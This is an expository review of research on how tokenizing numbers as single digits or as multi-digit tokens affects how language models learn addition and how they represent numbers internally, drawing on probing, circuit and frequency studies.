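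Comparisons like these can favour long tokens because a larger vocabulary gives a model more parameters. Hugging Face varied the number of layers to keep its models' parameter counts roughly equal, so extra parameters can't explain why its single-digit model did best on longer problems.

### Ten common tokens or a thousand rare ones

One explanation is that single-digit tokens are far more common. If a text contains *N* digits and splits them into tokens of *n* digits each, each possible token occurs on average

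*N* / (*n* × 10ⁿ)

times. With 30 million digits, each single-digit token occurs 3 million times. Each three-digit token occurs only 10,000 times, because there are 10 million tokens in total and a thousand different ones. As *The Languini Kitchen* (2023) notes, the number of training steps performed on a token is proportional to its frequency, and a larger vocabulary lowers the frequency of each token.

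The difference is much greater for pairs. There are 100 ways to pair two digits and a million ways to pair two three-digit numbers. If the 30 million digits consisted entirely of three-digit operands, they would make 5 million pairs, and each possible pair would appear five times on average. The same operands contain 15 million pairs of digits in matching columns, so each digit pair would appear 150,000 times on average. A model that had to learn every pair separately would have plenty of practice with single digits but almost none with three-digit numbers.

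Under three-digit tokenization, 87 has its own vector, which the model can learn only from text in which 87 occurs as a token. Under single-digit tokenization, 87 becomes the tokens 8 and 7, which also occur in 80, 17 and 2008, so a number can be rare without containing any rare tokens. If rare tokens cause much of the accuracy gap that Razeghi and colleagues found in GPT-J, the gap should be smaller in a single-digit model trained on the same text. Some gap could remain, because the text would still contain fewer calculations that involve rare numbers.

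In *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) used ordinary words to test how much rarity alone can matter. They added a copy of every token to a vocabulary of 16,000 and chose at random between the original and the copy each time a token occurred in the text. This halved every token's frequency but left the text split in the same places.

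The model needed about 17% more data to reach the same performance. Its *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose from 21.9 to 22.7, whereas halving the training data raised it to 25.3. The model learned similar vectors for most pairs of copies, especially the common ones, so what it learned about one copy largely carried over to the other.

A three-digit token is about 300 times rarer than a single digit, so its frequency is lower by slightly more than eight halvings. If each halving required 17% more data, a model would need nearly four times as much data in total. This estimate is rough because two copies of a word are interchangeable but 347 and 348 are different numbers, so less of what a model learns about one number should carry over to the other.

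The frequency explanation fits the Pythia results well. A model trained from scratch has to learn a thousand number tokens from arithmetic problems alone. A model first trained on ordinary text containing many numbers should lose less by using longer tokens. *Number Cookbook* also found that a pretrained model can still improve with three-digit tokens. After fine-tuning on about 50 million numerical problems with its tokenizer unchanged, Llama 3.1 8B matched or beat GPT-4o on several tasks, including adding decimals.

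### One loss for each output token

Another explanation is *output supervision*. Baeumel and colleagues argue that output tokens partly define the task a model learns. A model that writes 578 as one token gets a single loss for the whole number, while a model that writes it digit by digit gets a loss for each digit.

When a model predicts a number one digit at a time, each digit has its own loss, which shows which digit was wrong. When 578 is a single token, it has only one loss, and Baeumel and colleagues say a wrong answer then gets no credit for the digits that were right. The odds of guessing the whole answer are 1 in 1,000 either way.

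A model that predicts a three-digit number as a single token also gets a lower loss for partial knowledge. Suppose the answer is between 570 and 579, and the model gives each of these ten tokens a probability of 1/10. Its loss is ln 10 ≈ 2.30, compared with ln 1,000 ≈ 6.91 if it gave all 1,000 tokens equal probability. A digit-by-digit model has the same total loss, 0 + 0 + 2.30, if it gives the 5 and the 7 a probability of 1 and each possible last digit a probability of 1/10.

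The difference lies in how the model can acquire that knowledge. The loss changes with the logit of token *j* at the rate

*p*ⱼ − *y*ⱼ

where *p*ⱼ is the token's probability, and *y*ⱼ is 1 for the right token and 0 for all others. Training moves each logit in the opposite direction. For a model that guesses evenly among 1,000 numbers, the push on 578 is 0.999 upwards, and the push on every other number is 0.001 downwards. The number 579 has two digits in common with the answer, but it gets the same downward push as 123. The model must discover from many examples that 570 to 579 belong together. A model that writes digits gets an upward push on 5 from every answer in the 500s.

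Much of the benefit of separate digits therefore comes from using the same target in many problems. This reuse also makes digit tokens common, so an experiment has to be designed to separate the effect of reuse from the effect of frequency.

### Changing the input and the output separately

To test their explanation, Baeumel and colleagues varied the format of the operands and the format of the answer independently. This gave four combinations:

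- digits in, digits out
- whole numbers in, digits out
- digits in, whole numbers out
- whole numbers in, whole numbers out

All the networks had four layers, about 3.4 million parameters and the same vocabulary of 1,003 tokens, made up of the numbers from 0 to 999 and three symbols. The researchers trained them on three-digit sums and computed the loss only on the answer. They used ten random seeds for each of 18 training settings, for a total of 720 networks.

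The numbers were written backwards, so 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. The model then doesn't have to look ahead for carries, which makes the comparison of the formats cleaner.

At the setting they selected for comparison, the networks that output digits learned quickly and reliably, whether their input was digits or whole numbers. The networks that output whole numbers learned less reliably with either kind of input. Output supervision predicts both results. Their probes also showed that a network's output format affected which digits of the answer were present inside it.

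The researchers then selected the five most accurate saved networks in each group. They also repeated the experiment with numbers written in the normal order and selected the best four. The averages on 500 withheld sums were as follows.

| Operands | Answer | Written backwards | Normal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 100% | 100% |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 98.6% | 100% |
| Digits | Whole numbers | 98.9% | 95.7% |
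| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 85.3% | 89.9% |

These results give less support to output supervision as the explanation. With numbers written backwards, switching only the answer from digits to whole numbers lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, and switching only the operands lowered it by 1.4. Switching both lowered it by 14.7. The input format therefore matters a great deal, at least when the answer is written as a whole number. In that case, networks given the operands as digits were almost 14 points more accurate than those given whole numbers.

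In the normal order, how a network wrote numbers affected its accuracy more than how it read them. Every selected network that wrote digits got every sum right. The networks that wrote whole numbers averaged below 100% with either input, though reading digits raised their average by about six points.

The results for networks that read and write each number as a single token give an estimate of how much of this is chance. For these networks, writing the numbers backwards only renames the tokens. The token 743 replaces 347, and both are arbitrary labels to an untrained network. The task is therefore the same in both columns, so the difference between 85.3% and 89.9% must come from the choice of seeds, settings and networks. A 14-point difference is probably too large to come from those choices alone, but the difference between 98.6% and 98.9% is not evidence of a real effect.

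The groups also differed in their training settings. All five selected networks with digits in and whole numbers out used a learning rate ten times that of the researchers' main comparison of training curves. At that rate, some of these networks learned to write whole numbers almost perfectly, so part of the difficulty may be finding the right setting. The researchers also selected the networks by their accuracy on the same 500 sums, so the averages somewhat overstate their accuracy.

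### What the whole-number networks lacked

The large drop when both the input and output use whole-number tokens may occur because nothing in the data then shows which digits a number contains. When the operands are split into digits, the input shows that 347 + 231 and 157 + 431 both have 7 and 1 in the units place. The network still has to learn which digits make up each of the thousand output tokens, but it doesn't have to learn this for the operands. Splitting the output into digits provides similar information through the training targets. With whole numbers on both sides, the network has to infer any digit structure from which pairs of input tokens produce which output tokens.

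Another result in *Number Cookbook* is consistent with this. The paper also tested tokenizers that split numbers at random points, so the same number could be split differently each time it appeared. Models trained this way handled longer numbers better than models with fixed tokens of the same maximum size, but worse than single-digit models. Random splits would help a model connect a long token with the shorter ones it is made of.

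Frequency could also explain the drop. Over a full run of 200,000 steps with 256 sums each, a network trains on 51.2 million sums. The researchers drew the answers evenly from 0 to 999, so each whole-number answer was the target about 51,000 times and each digit about 15 million times. The networks with whole-number outputs had to produce more at once, and their targets were also about 300 times rarer. The experiment cannot show which difference made learning harder.

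On the input side, some tokens were much rarer still. The researchers drew the answer first and then drew the first operand from the numbers between 0 and the answer. The probability that a given operand equals *k* is therefore

(1/(*k* + 1) + 1/(*k* + 2) + … + 1/1,000) / 1,000.

Over a full training run, 0 occurs as an operand about 770,000 times and 999 only about 100 times. If rare tokens are the problem, networks that read whole numbers should make more mistakes with large operands than networks that read digits. Baeumel and colleagues didn't report accuracy by operand, and their test set of 500 sums is too small to measure it for large operands, because only about 1% of such sums, or about five, have an operand of 900 or more. But testing the saved networks on more sums with large operands would require no new training.

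### Evidence from other tasks

The number of possible outputs is probably not what makes whole-number answers hard. *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (2026) tested this in small models that predicted text one byte at a time, giving them extra output tokens that were never correct. Raising the number of possible outputs from 256 to 4,096 changed the loss from 2.259 to 2.264, well within the variation between runs. Every network in the experiment by Baeumel and colleagues also had the same 1,003 possible outputs, including those that needed only ten.

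*Over-Tokenized Transformer* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also tested larger input and output units separately, using an artificial language with three characters. In one version, each input token represented the latest three characters, giving 27 possible tokens. In another, the model predicted the next three characters together, but the researchers kept only the first when generating text. Larger input units helped models of every size tested, while larger output units hurt a model with 2.4 million parameters but helped one with 85 million.

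The output results support part of the output supervision argument, since a small model did worse when it had to predict more at once. They also suggest that a large enough model could benefit from larger units, but *Number Cookbook* found no such benefit for arithmetic at 3 billion parameters. The input results seem to contradict the 14-point difference in the addition networks, but the set-ups are quite different. The 27 input tokens are all common, and each overlaps with the next, so the model effectively receives every character several times.

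With BitTokens, a model can produce a long number in one pass by predicting all 64 bits at once, and models trained this way still multiplied almost perfectly. Each bit has its own loss during training. This result fits the output-supervision explanation if the benefit comes from scoring the parts of an answer separately rather than from spreading them over several passes. It also fits the frequency explanation, because a bit has only two possible values and both are extremely common.

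Separate scoring isn't enough, however. Kreitner and colleagues also tested FoNE, which represents a number as positions on circles and reads the answer off digit by digit in one pass. It got 76.7% of additions right but only 16.4% of multiplications. They attribute the low multiplication score to the difficulty of multiplying on circles. When they replaced the bits in BitTokens with decimal digits, its multiplication score fell from 0.992 to 0.526.

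### Separating rarity from granularity

An experiment could make digit tokens rare without making them longer. *Two Counterexamples to Tokenization and the Noiseless Channel* (2024) did something similar with ordinary text, replacing the most common tokens with randomly chosen duplicates and merging the duplicates back together before scoring the output.

In the addition experiment, each digit could have 300 output aliases. Whenever the answer contained a 5, the training target for that digit would be one of its 300 aliases, chosen at random. Each alias would then be the target about 51,000 times, as often as a whole-number answer, but the network would still write one digit per pass. The researchers would feed the ordinary 5 back into the network for the next pass, so that only the targets became rarer. To score a digit, they would add the probabilities of its 300 aliases.

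A second new group would produce the whole answer in one pass through three outputs, one for each digit. Each output would select from ten digits and have its own loss. Together with the original formats, this gives four groups.

| | Common targets | Rare targets |
|---|---|---|
| One digit per pass | Ordinary digits | Digits with 300 aliases |
| Whole number in one pass | Three separate digit outputs | One token per number |

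If the aliases caused as much trouble as whole-number tokens and the three separate outputs caused none, frequency would explain the difference. If only the three outputs caused trouble, the cause would be having to work out the whole answer in one pass. If both new groups learned easily, neither rare targets nor a single pass would be enough to cause the problem, and the most likely cause would be the lack of a separate loss for each digit.

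The aliases would add noise, because no network can predict a random choice. Even a perfect network would have a loss of ln 300 = 5.70 on every digit. This noise might slow learning for reasons unrelated to arithmetic, so the experiment should also include groups with fewer aliases, such as 3 and 30, to see whether performance falls steadily as the targets become rarer. Each group would need both kinds of input, since the effect of whole-number answers depended so strongly on how the network read the operands. The researchers should choose the training settings on one set of sums and report results on another, for all ten seeds.

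The answer would matter beyond small networks, because researchers routinely compare language models that use different number formats. Baeumel and colleagues examined 120 papers on numerical reasoning from major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Only 11 mentioned how the models tokenize numbers, and 83 compared single-digit with multi-digit models without pointing out the difference. In Kreitner and colleagues' tests with minimal reasoning, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which uses single-digit tokens, got 20.6% of multiplications right, while GPT-5, which does not, got 14.2%. But Gemini also generated about five times as many tokens per problem, and the two models differ in many other ways.

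### Recall, rules and procedures

The networks that read and wrote each number whole correctly answered 85.3% of the sums withheld from training, so they had learned more than a list of sums. Three-digit tokens would be a severe handicap for a model that could only recall sums, because it would have to memorize each of the half-million possible sums.

When numbers are split into single digits, it is harder to tell whether a model is recalling answers or using an algorithm, because column addition also relies on a small table of memorized sums. According to the frequency explanation, that table is easy to memorize, while the table for three-digit tokens is too large for the training data to cover thoroughly.

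On the heuristics account, a network with three-digit tokens doesn't need to learn the whole table, because a rule can cover many tokens at once. A rule that favours answers ending in 8, for example, covers 100 tokens. But the network has to learn which rules apply to each token, and it gets less training on rare tokens. Output supervision adds that producing the whole answer at once requires rules for its size and all its digits in the same pass, while a network that writes one digit at a time can use fewer rules in each pass.

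If the structured computation account is right, the slow part of learning is finding the right vector for each of a thousand numbers. That would explain why base 10 lost most of its advantage when researchers fine-tuned Pythia models that were already trained. Hong and colleagues' results also fit this account, because placing the number vectors on a helix sped up learning about as much as switching to single digits did.

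Output supervision explains the fine-tuning result less easily. Fine-tuning still scores each three-digit token as a whole, so single digits should have kept their advantage if this were the main difficulty. However, the pretrained models might have learned to handle larger outputs before fine-tuning. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a model on arithmetic with number tokens it has never seen, once with the vectors it learned for the old tokens and once with random vectors. If three-digit tokens were hard to learn only with random vectors, the difficulty would lie in learning the numbers rather than in producing them whole.

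## Whether the tokenizer changes the mechanism inside

Networks learn addition faster with single-digit tokens than with three-digit tokens, but they might end up adding the same way with either. Most studies of the mechanism can't show whether they do, because they looked at only one kind of model. Nikankin and colleagues found a bag of heuristics in four models, all of which have multi-digit number tokens. They warn that models with single-digit tokens might work differently, because the algorithms people use depend on splitting numbers into digits.

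Nobody appears to have repeated their analysis on a model that tokenizes each digit separately. Naganna and colleagues extended it in 2026, but they chose Llama models because having one token for every number from 0 to 999 makes individual neurons easier to study. In a single-digit model, each operand takes up several positions and the answer takes several forward passes, so researchers would have to find the important neurons separately for each digit of the answer.

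Even if a single-digit model did add differently, the tokenizer might not be the reason. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) points out that the heuristics findings come from large pretrained models whose training data never required them to learn a systematic carry. It studied a small network trained on multiplication, with a space before each digit of the answer. At each space, the network encoded the incoming carry and predicted the next digit. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) similarly describes five-digit addition as a chain of subtasks, such as adding two digits and checking for a carry, and reports that its model learned each digit of the answer independently. Both studies suggest that a network working digit by digit can learn something close to column addition. But these networks were also trained on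 arithmetic far more systematically than Llama was, so the studies don't show what the tokenizer contributes.

### Which digits are ready when the answer begins

Baeumel and colleagues compared the formats by training small addition networks with every combination of digits and whole numbers as input and output. Their *minimal computation hypothesis* was that a network computes only what the loss requires at each position, since training does not directly reward it for more. At the "=" sign, a network that writes 578 as one token should therefore have computed all three digits, while a network that writes single digits should have computed only the first.

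To check this, they trained a separate probe for each digit of the answer at each of the four layers, using the activity at the "=" sign for 5,000 sums. In the main experiment, the networks wrote numbers backwards, so the units digit came first. In networks that wrote single digits, the probes could read the units digit but did little better than guessing on the tens and hundreds. In networks that wrote whole numbers, the probes could read all three digits by the last layer. This was true whether the networks read digits or whole numbers.

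A more flexible probe also found later digits in the middle layers of one digit-writing group, but not in the last layer. Baeumel and colleagues think the probe itself was computing part of the sum.

The output format changes when a network computes each digit, but not necessarily how it computes them. A network that writes a three-digit answer one digit at a time could use the same method as one that writes the whole number at once, spread over three passes.

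One result does suggest a difference in method. A probe for digits arranged on a circle failed in the networks that both read and wrote each number whole, although these networks got most of the sums right. Baeumel and colleagues think these networks don't encode the answer's digits in a circular form. The same probe worked in the other three groups, so on these three-digit sums, the networks seem to have needed to read or write numbers digit by digit to develop a circular code.

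They then repeated the experiment with numbers in the normal order, where the first digit can depend on a carry from digits the network has not yet written. The probes for later digits improved in the networks that wrote single digits:

| Operands | Digit of the answer | Numbers written backwards | Normal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Second | 11% | 29% |
| Digits | Third | 10% | 13% |
| Whole numbers | Second | 12% | 69% |
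| Whole numbers | Third | 18% | 56% |

The loss at the first position still scores only the first digit. But to get that digit right, the network must compute whether the tens will produce a carry, which gives some information about the tens digit. The most likely tens digit is 0 with a carry and 9 without one. If digits are evenly distributed, a probe that could detect only the carry would predict the tens digit correctly 19% of the time.

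The networks that read single digits reached 29%, so they may have computed little more than the carry. Those that read whole numbers reached 69%, which means they had usually computed the tens digit before they needed to write it.

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that a network's internals depend on the output format and hardly at all on the input format. This fits the results for backwards numbers well, but not those for numbers in the normal order. With the normal order, both groups of networks wrote single digits and got every test sum right, but the group that read whole numbers computed much more of the answer in advance. A language model uses the same tokenizer for reading and writing, so the tokenization of either its input or its output could affect its mechanism.

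### How many pathways Gemma 2 has

The digit-circuit study, *Modular Arithmetic*, focused on Llama 3 and OLMo 2, but its appendix provides a more realistic test by covering Gemma 2 9B, a pretrained model with single-digit tokens. According to the abstract, digit circuits exist whether a model encodes a number digit by digit or as one token. A 2026 paper by Baeumel and colleagues, which shares three authors with *Modular Arithmetic*, cites it as evidence that models develop three digit circuits with multi-digit tokens but only one with single-digit tokens.

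The appendix supports the later description better, though that description isn't quite accurate either. The researchers looked at Gemma just before it wrote the first digit of a three-digit answer, starting at layer 28, where information about the operands reaches the last position. The circuit for the hundreds digit included 70% to 90% of the neurons in an average layer and continued to the end of the network. The circuit for the tens digit was also large in layers 28 to 31, but then shrank drastically. There was no circuit for the units digit, because no neuron's activity depended strongly enough on the units. Gemma therefore had one main pathway and a second, short-lived one, which the researchers think may check for a carry.

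This fits the shortcut the same group had proposed for Gemma and Mistral, which uses a one-digit lookahead. It also fits the small networks whose inputs and outputs had digits in the normal order. None of the problems in the Gemma test involved a carry, but the model had no advance information about that, so it would still have had to check for one.

The causal evidence is weaker for Gemma than for Llama. When the researchers replaced the activity of Gemma's hundreds circuit with activity from another problem, the probability of the other problem's hundreds digit rose by 87 to 92 percentage points. They call this result somewhat trivial because they had replaced most of the neurons in those layers. They report no such test for the tens circuit.

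They also examined only the first of the three passes. Gemma writes the tens digit in the second pass, and nobody has shown which neurons it uses for that. If it used the same ones, it would have a single routine that it applies to each column in turn, as a person does on paper; otherwise, it would still have separate digit circuits, but they would work one after another instead of side by side. Calculating Fisher scores for all three passes would show how far the neurons overlap. Researchers could then test for a shared routine by copying the activity from the pass in which Gemma adds 4 and 3 in the hundreds column into the pass in which it writes a tens digit, and checking whether it writes 7.

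### Digits inside a three-digit token

Other evidence suggests that models with different tokenizers represent numbers in similar ways. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) compared Llama 3 8B, which has three-digit tokens, with Mistral 7B, which has single-digit tokens. For each model, they trained one probe per digit position on numbers up to 2,000. Each probe mapped the model's vector for a number to a point on a circle of period 10. They then reconstructed the number by combining the digits read from the probes.

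Reading each base-10 digit from its own circle gave every digit correctly for 91% of 200 numbers left out of training in Llama and 92% in Mistral, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Accuracy typically stayed below 20% with other bases, and it was below 1% when the whole number was read from a single circle.

The result for Llama is more surprising because its tokenizer gives 375 a single arbitrary ID, and a vocabulary of a thousand number tokens would suit base 1,000 better than base 10. Levy and Geva suggest that models learn decimal digits because they are often needed to process text, and because separate digits are less sensitive to noise. If a model stored 120 as a single quantity, a 1% error could turn it into 121, but an error of that size on the circle representing one digit would be too small to change the digit.

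Llama's mistakes also look like errors in single digits. When it added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the units digit.

Mistral's score is weaker evidence because its tokenizer already splits numbers into digits. To pass the test, the model only has to copy the first digits of a number to its last position. The score also doesn't show that Mistral arranges digits on a circle. If the ten digits have clearly separate signals, a linear probe can map those signals to any ten points, including points on a circle.

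Levy and Geva tested the circles more directly in Llama, using prompts such as "375 + 0 =". They flipped the part of the vector that encoded one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should change that digit by 5. Flipping the tens digit, for example, should turn 375 into 325. The model gave the intended number 10% to 15% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a random replacement, so the circles have some influence, though Llama may also represent the number in other ways. They did not run this test on Mistral, and adding zero requires little arithmetic. The comparison between tokenizers therefore covers how the models represent numbers but not how they add them.

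*The Shape of Addition* (2026) examined a model that added several numbers and wrote the sum one digit at a time. The model's final-layer vectors formed ten clusters, one for each digit, as expected just before it chooses between ten digits. Each cluster was further divided by the carry coming into the column, and errors were common in the zones between clusters. The model thus represented the carry as well as the digit, as column addition requires.

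Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, report even closer similarity between models. They broke down the number vectors of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi-4 families into waves and found that all eight had the same 63 strongest frequencies. They chose 63 because it was the largest cutoff that gave a perfect match. The match was much weaker for a random sample of other tokens.

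The models also use these codes. Štefánik and colleagues took multiplications and divisions that a model had got wrong and moved its internal activity towards the wave pattern for the correct answer. Depending on the model and the layer, this corrected up to 30% of the multiplication errors and up to 42% of the division errors.

The study shows that the codes are similar across developers and model sizes. However, all these models have multi-digit number tokens, so the study doesn't show whether models with single-digit tokenizers use similar codes. The same comparison wouldn't be possible for Mistral or Gemma, whose vocabularies have vectors for ten digits instead of a thousand numbers.

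### Peaks that come from number frequencies

Models could also have similar waves because they learned from similar text. *Convergent Evolution* counted how often each number from 0 to 999 appears in a large collection of educational web pages, then broke the counts down into waves. The counts alone had peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10, as the number vectors in language models do.

This is probably because people use round numbers so often. If every tenth number in a list stands out, the list contains a wave of period 10, along with shorter waves that fit into ten steps a whole number of times, such as those of period 5 and 2. A high count might suggest that a number ends in 0, but the counts don't help identify most last digits, since they can't distinguish a number ending in 3 from one ending in 7.

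The study therefore tested separately whether a linear probe could read a number's remainder after division by *T*. It adjusted the probe's accuracy for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/*T*) / (1 − 1/*T*)

For the last digit, *T* is 10. Guessing gives a κ of 0, an accuracy of 55% gives 0.5, and perfect accuracy gives 1.

The researchers also proved that a peak is necessary for a linear probe to succeed, but not sufficient. Their proof uses a code that stores each number as a single value. Write the number as 10*m* + *r*, so that *r* is the last digit and *m* is the rest, and consider two such codes:

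- *r* + 0.001*m*, which stores 17 as 7.001 and 347 as 7.034
- *r* + 20*m*, which stores 17 as 27 and 347 as 687

Under the first code, every number below 1,000 that ends in 7 lies between 7 and 7.1, so a probe can easily read the last digit. Under the second, these numbers lie at 7, 27, 47 and so on, and numbers with every other last digit lie between them. A linear probe can only divide the line into ten stretches, and any long stretch contains every last digit about equally often, so the probe can get at most 10.9% of last digits right, barely better than guessing.

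But the waves that repeat every ten numbers are equally strong in both codes. Their strength depends on how far apart the averages for the ten possible last digits are, and neighbouring averages are 1 apart in both codes. Whether the last digit is readable also depends on how much numbers with the same last digit differ from one another, which a plot of the waves doesn't show.

This happens in trained networks too. The researchers trained a Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, and an LSTM, an older type, on the same 10 billion tokens. The LSTM's number vectors had stronger waves at period 10 than the Transformer's, but the probe could not recover the last digit from them. It could recover the digit from the Transformer's vectors, with a κ of 0.85.

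They also changed the training data or limited how much of it the Transformer could see at once. Every version had nearly the same peaks, but the last digit was not equally readable:

| What the network learned from | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Normal text | 0.85 |
| Normal text, at most eight numbers visible at once | 0.77 |
| Normal text, only one number visible at once | 0.45 |
| Normal text, in pieces of two tokens | 0.41 |
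| Text with runs of numbers taken from other documents | 0.29 |
| Text with every number replaced by a random one | About 0 |

In the last version, the researchers drew the random numbers in a way that kept each number's frequency the same. A team of 11 players might become a team of 640, but 11 would still appear as often as before in the text as a whole. The network could learn almost nothing about a number except how common it was.

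A network's number vectors can have waves of period 2, 5 and 10 simply because they reflect how common each number is. A network that adds with circles needs the same waves, so researchers who find them may wrongly conclude that the network adds this way. Razeghi and colleagues suspected that number frequencies could make a model appear to reason better than it does, and here they could also make its mechanism appear more orderly than it is.

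*Convergent Evolution* criticizes Zhou and colleagues, among others, for relying on such peaks. The criticism doesn't affect experiments that changed the waves and measured the answers, as Zhou and colleagues did by removing waves from GPT-2-XL and Kantamneni and Tegmark did by inserting a helix into GPT-J. It does weaken the evidence from Štefánik and colleagues' 63 shared frequencies, because models trained on similar text might share those frequencies even if they used them differently.

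Pretrained models do pass the stricter test. In eight models, from GPT-2 to the much larger DeepSeek-V3, κ for the last digit was at least 0.99. Unlike Llama 3's vocabulary, GPT-2's BPE vocabulary lacks tokens for some numbers, so a model doesn't need regular number tokens to develop a readable code. None of the eight models splits numbers into single digits.

A readable code also seems to help with arithmetic. In further training on six- and nine-digit addition, a network first trained on normal text improved much faster than one first trained on random numbers. But the second network also lacked everything else that text can teach about numbers, which may explain some of the difference.

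### When addition itself produces the code

The networks described so far learned their codes from ordinary text. The researchers also trained networks on addition alone, and in these the tokenizer made a clear difference. All of these networks used three-digit tokens, so sums below 1,000 took one token and sums with up to nine digits took several.

In a long sum, such as 302600 + 100700 = 403300, the last tokens are 600 and 700. They add up to 1300, but the network has to write 300 and carry the 1. In general, each token of the answer is

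*c* = (*a* + *b* + carry) mod 1000

where *a* and *b* are the matching tokens of the operands. The network must treat 300 and 1300 alike when it writes this token, which a circular code does naturally. Every circle whose period divides 1,000 is useful for this, including those of period 2, 5 and 10. The researchers tried two optimizers, with two random starting points for each, and these circles appeared every time.

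Sums below 1,000 never have to wrap around in this way, so they fit circles of period 1,000, circles of period 1,111 or a straight line equally well. The networks trained on these sums developed different waves depending on the optimizer and the starting point, and the last digit stayed unreadable. Of the two networks trained with the AdamW optimizer, one suddenly learned to solve new sums late in training and the other never did. A network can therefore learn single-token addition without a readable last digit in its number vectors. This fits with what Baeumel and colleagues found, since they did not detect circular digits in the networks that read and wrote whole numbers.

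Long sums differ from short ones in other ways, so the researchers also ran a comparison that changed only the tokenizer. On six-digit addition, a network with three-digit tokens developed the circles, while one with a token for nearly every six-digit number did not. This is the most direct evidence that a tokenizer can change how a network represents numbers. However, the second network needed up to a million number tokens, and it may have seen each one too rarely to learn any representation of it.

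The numeral system also affects which codes a network learns. Networks trained on six-digit sums in base 15 developed readable codes for periods 3, 5 and 15, instead of the 2, 5 and 10 seen in base 10, while those trained in base 16 developed no readable codes.

By the same reasoning, single-digit tokens should favour a circle of period 10, because each digit of the answer is a sum modulo 10. This effect may be weaker, though, because a network could memorize the sums of all hundred pairs of digits.

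These experiments also help explain why Llama 3 has periodic codes even though it answers short sums in one token. A model can learn such a code from ordinary text before it learns much arithmetic, and long sums in the training data could reinforce it. The tokenizer is therefore only one of several influences on the code in a pretrained model. But the experiments mainly examined number vectors, and two networks with the same vectors could still add them differently.

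### What claims about "language models" cover

Researchers often describe how language models do arithmetic without mentioning how the models tokenize numbers. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers, which they found by searching the titles at four major conferences for words such as "math" and "arithmetic". They found that 83 papers compared models that give each digit its own token with models that group digits together, without saying so. Another 20 tested only one kind without explaining why, and 6 included models whose tokenizers they could not identify.

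Of the 11 papers that mention tokenization, three compare models with different schemes and discuss how the difference affects the comparison. Four deliberately use only one kind of model, two train their own models, and two mention tokenization only as background. Baeumel and colleagues don't argue that the 83 comparisons are wrong. The effect could be negligible in some and decisive in others, and readers can't tell which without knowing what tokenizers the models use.

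Most of the survey concerns how well models perform, but the same problem affects claims about mechanisms. The main findings come from these models:

| Finding | Models with multi-digit number tokens | Models with single-digit tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off heuristic neurons lowers accuracy | GPT-J, Pythia, Llama 3 | None |
| Removing waves lowers accuracy | GPT-2-XL | None |
| A helix can replace a number's vector | GPT-J, Pythia, Llama 3.1 | None |
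| Swapping a digit circuit changes one digit of the answer | Llama 3, OLMo 2 | Gemma 2, first digit only |
| Probes can read each decimal digit of a number | Llama 3 | Mistral |
| The model looks one digit ahead for carries | Llama 3, between tokens | Mistral, Gemma |

The strongest evidence for both heuristics and structured computation comes from models that produce a three-digit answer in one pass. This evidence may not apply to Qwen3 or Gemma 3, which write one digit at a time. The evidence from both kinds of tokenizer is more about how models read digits and where they make carrying errors than about how they combine two operands.

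A fair comparison would use models that differ only in their tokenizers. Hugging Face has already trained such models, though researchers would have to test them on short problems that they can solve. Researchers could look for heuristic neurons in each model and switch them off, repeating the search for every output token. If single-digit models also relied on many overlapping rules within each column, then three-digit tokens would not be what produces the bag of heuristics. If single-digit models used one small set of neurons for every column, the tokenizer would have changed the mechanism as well as the speed of learning.
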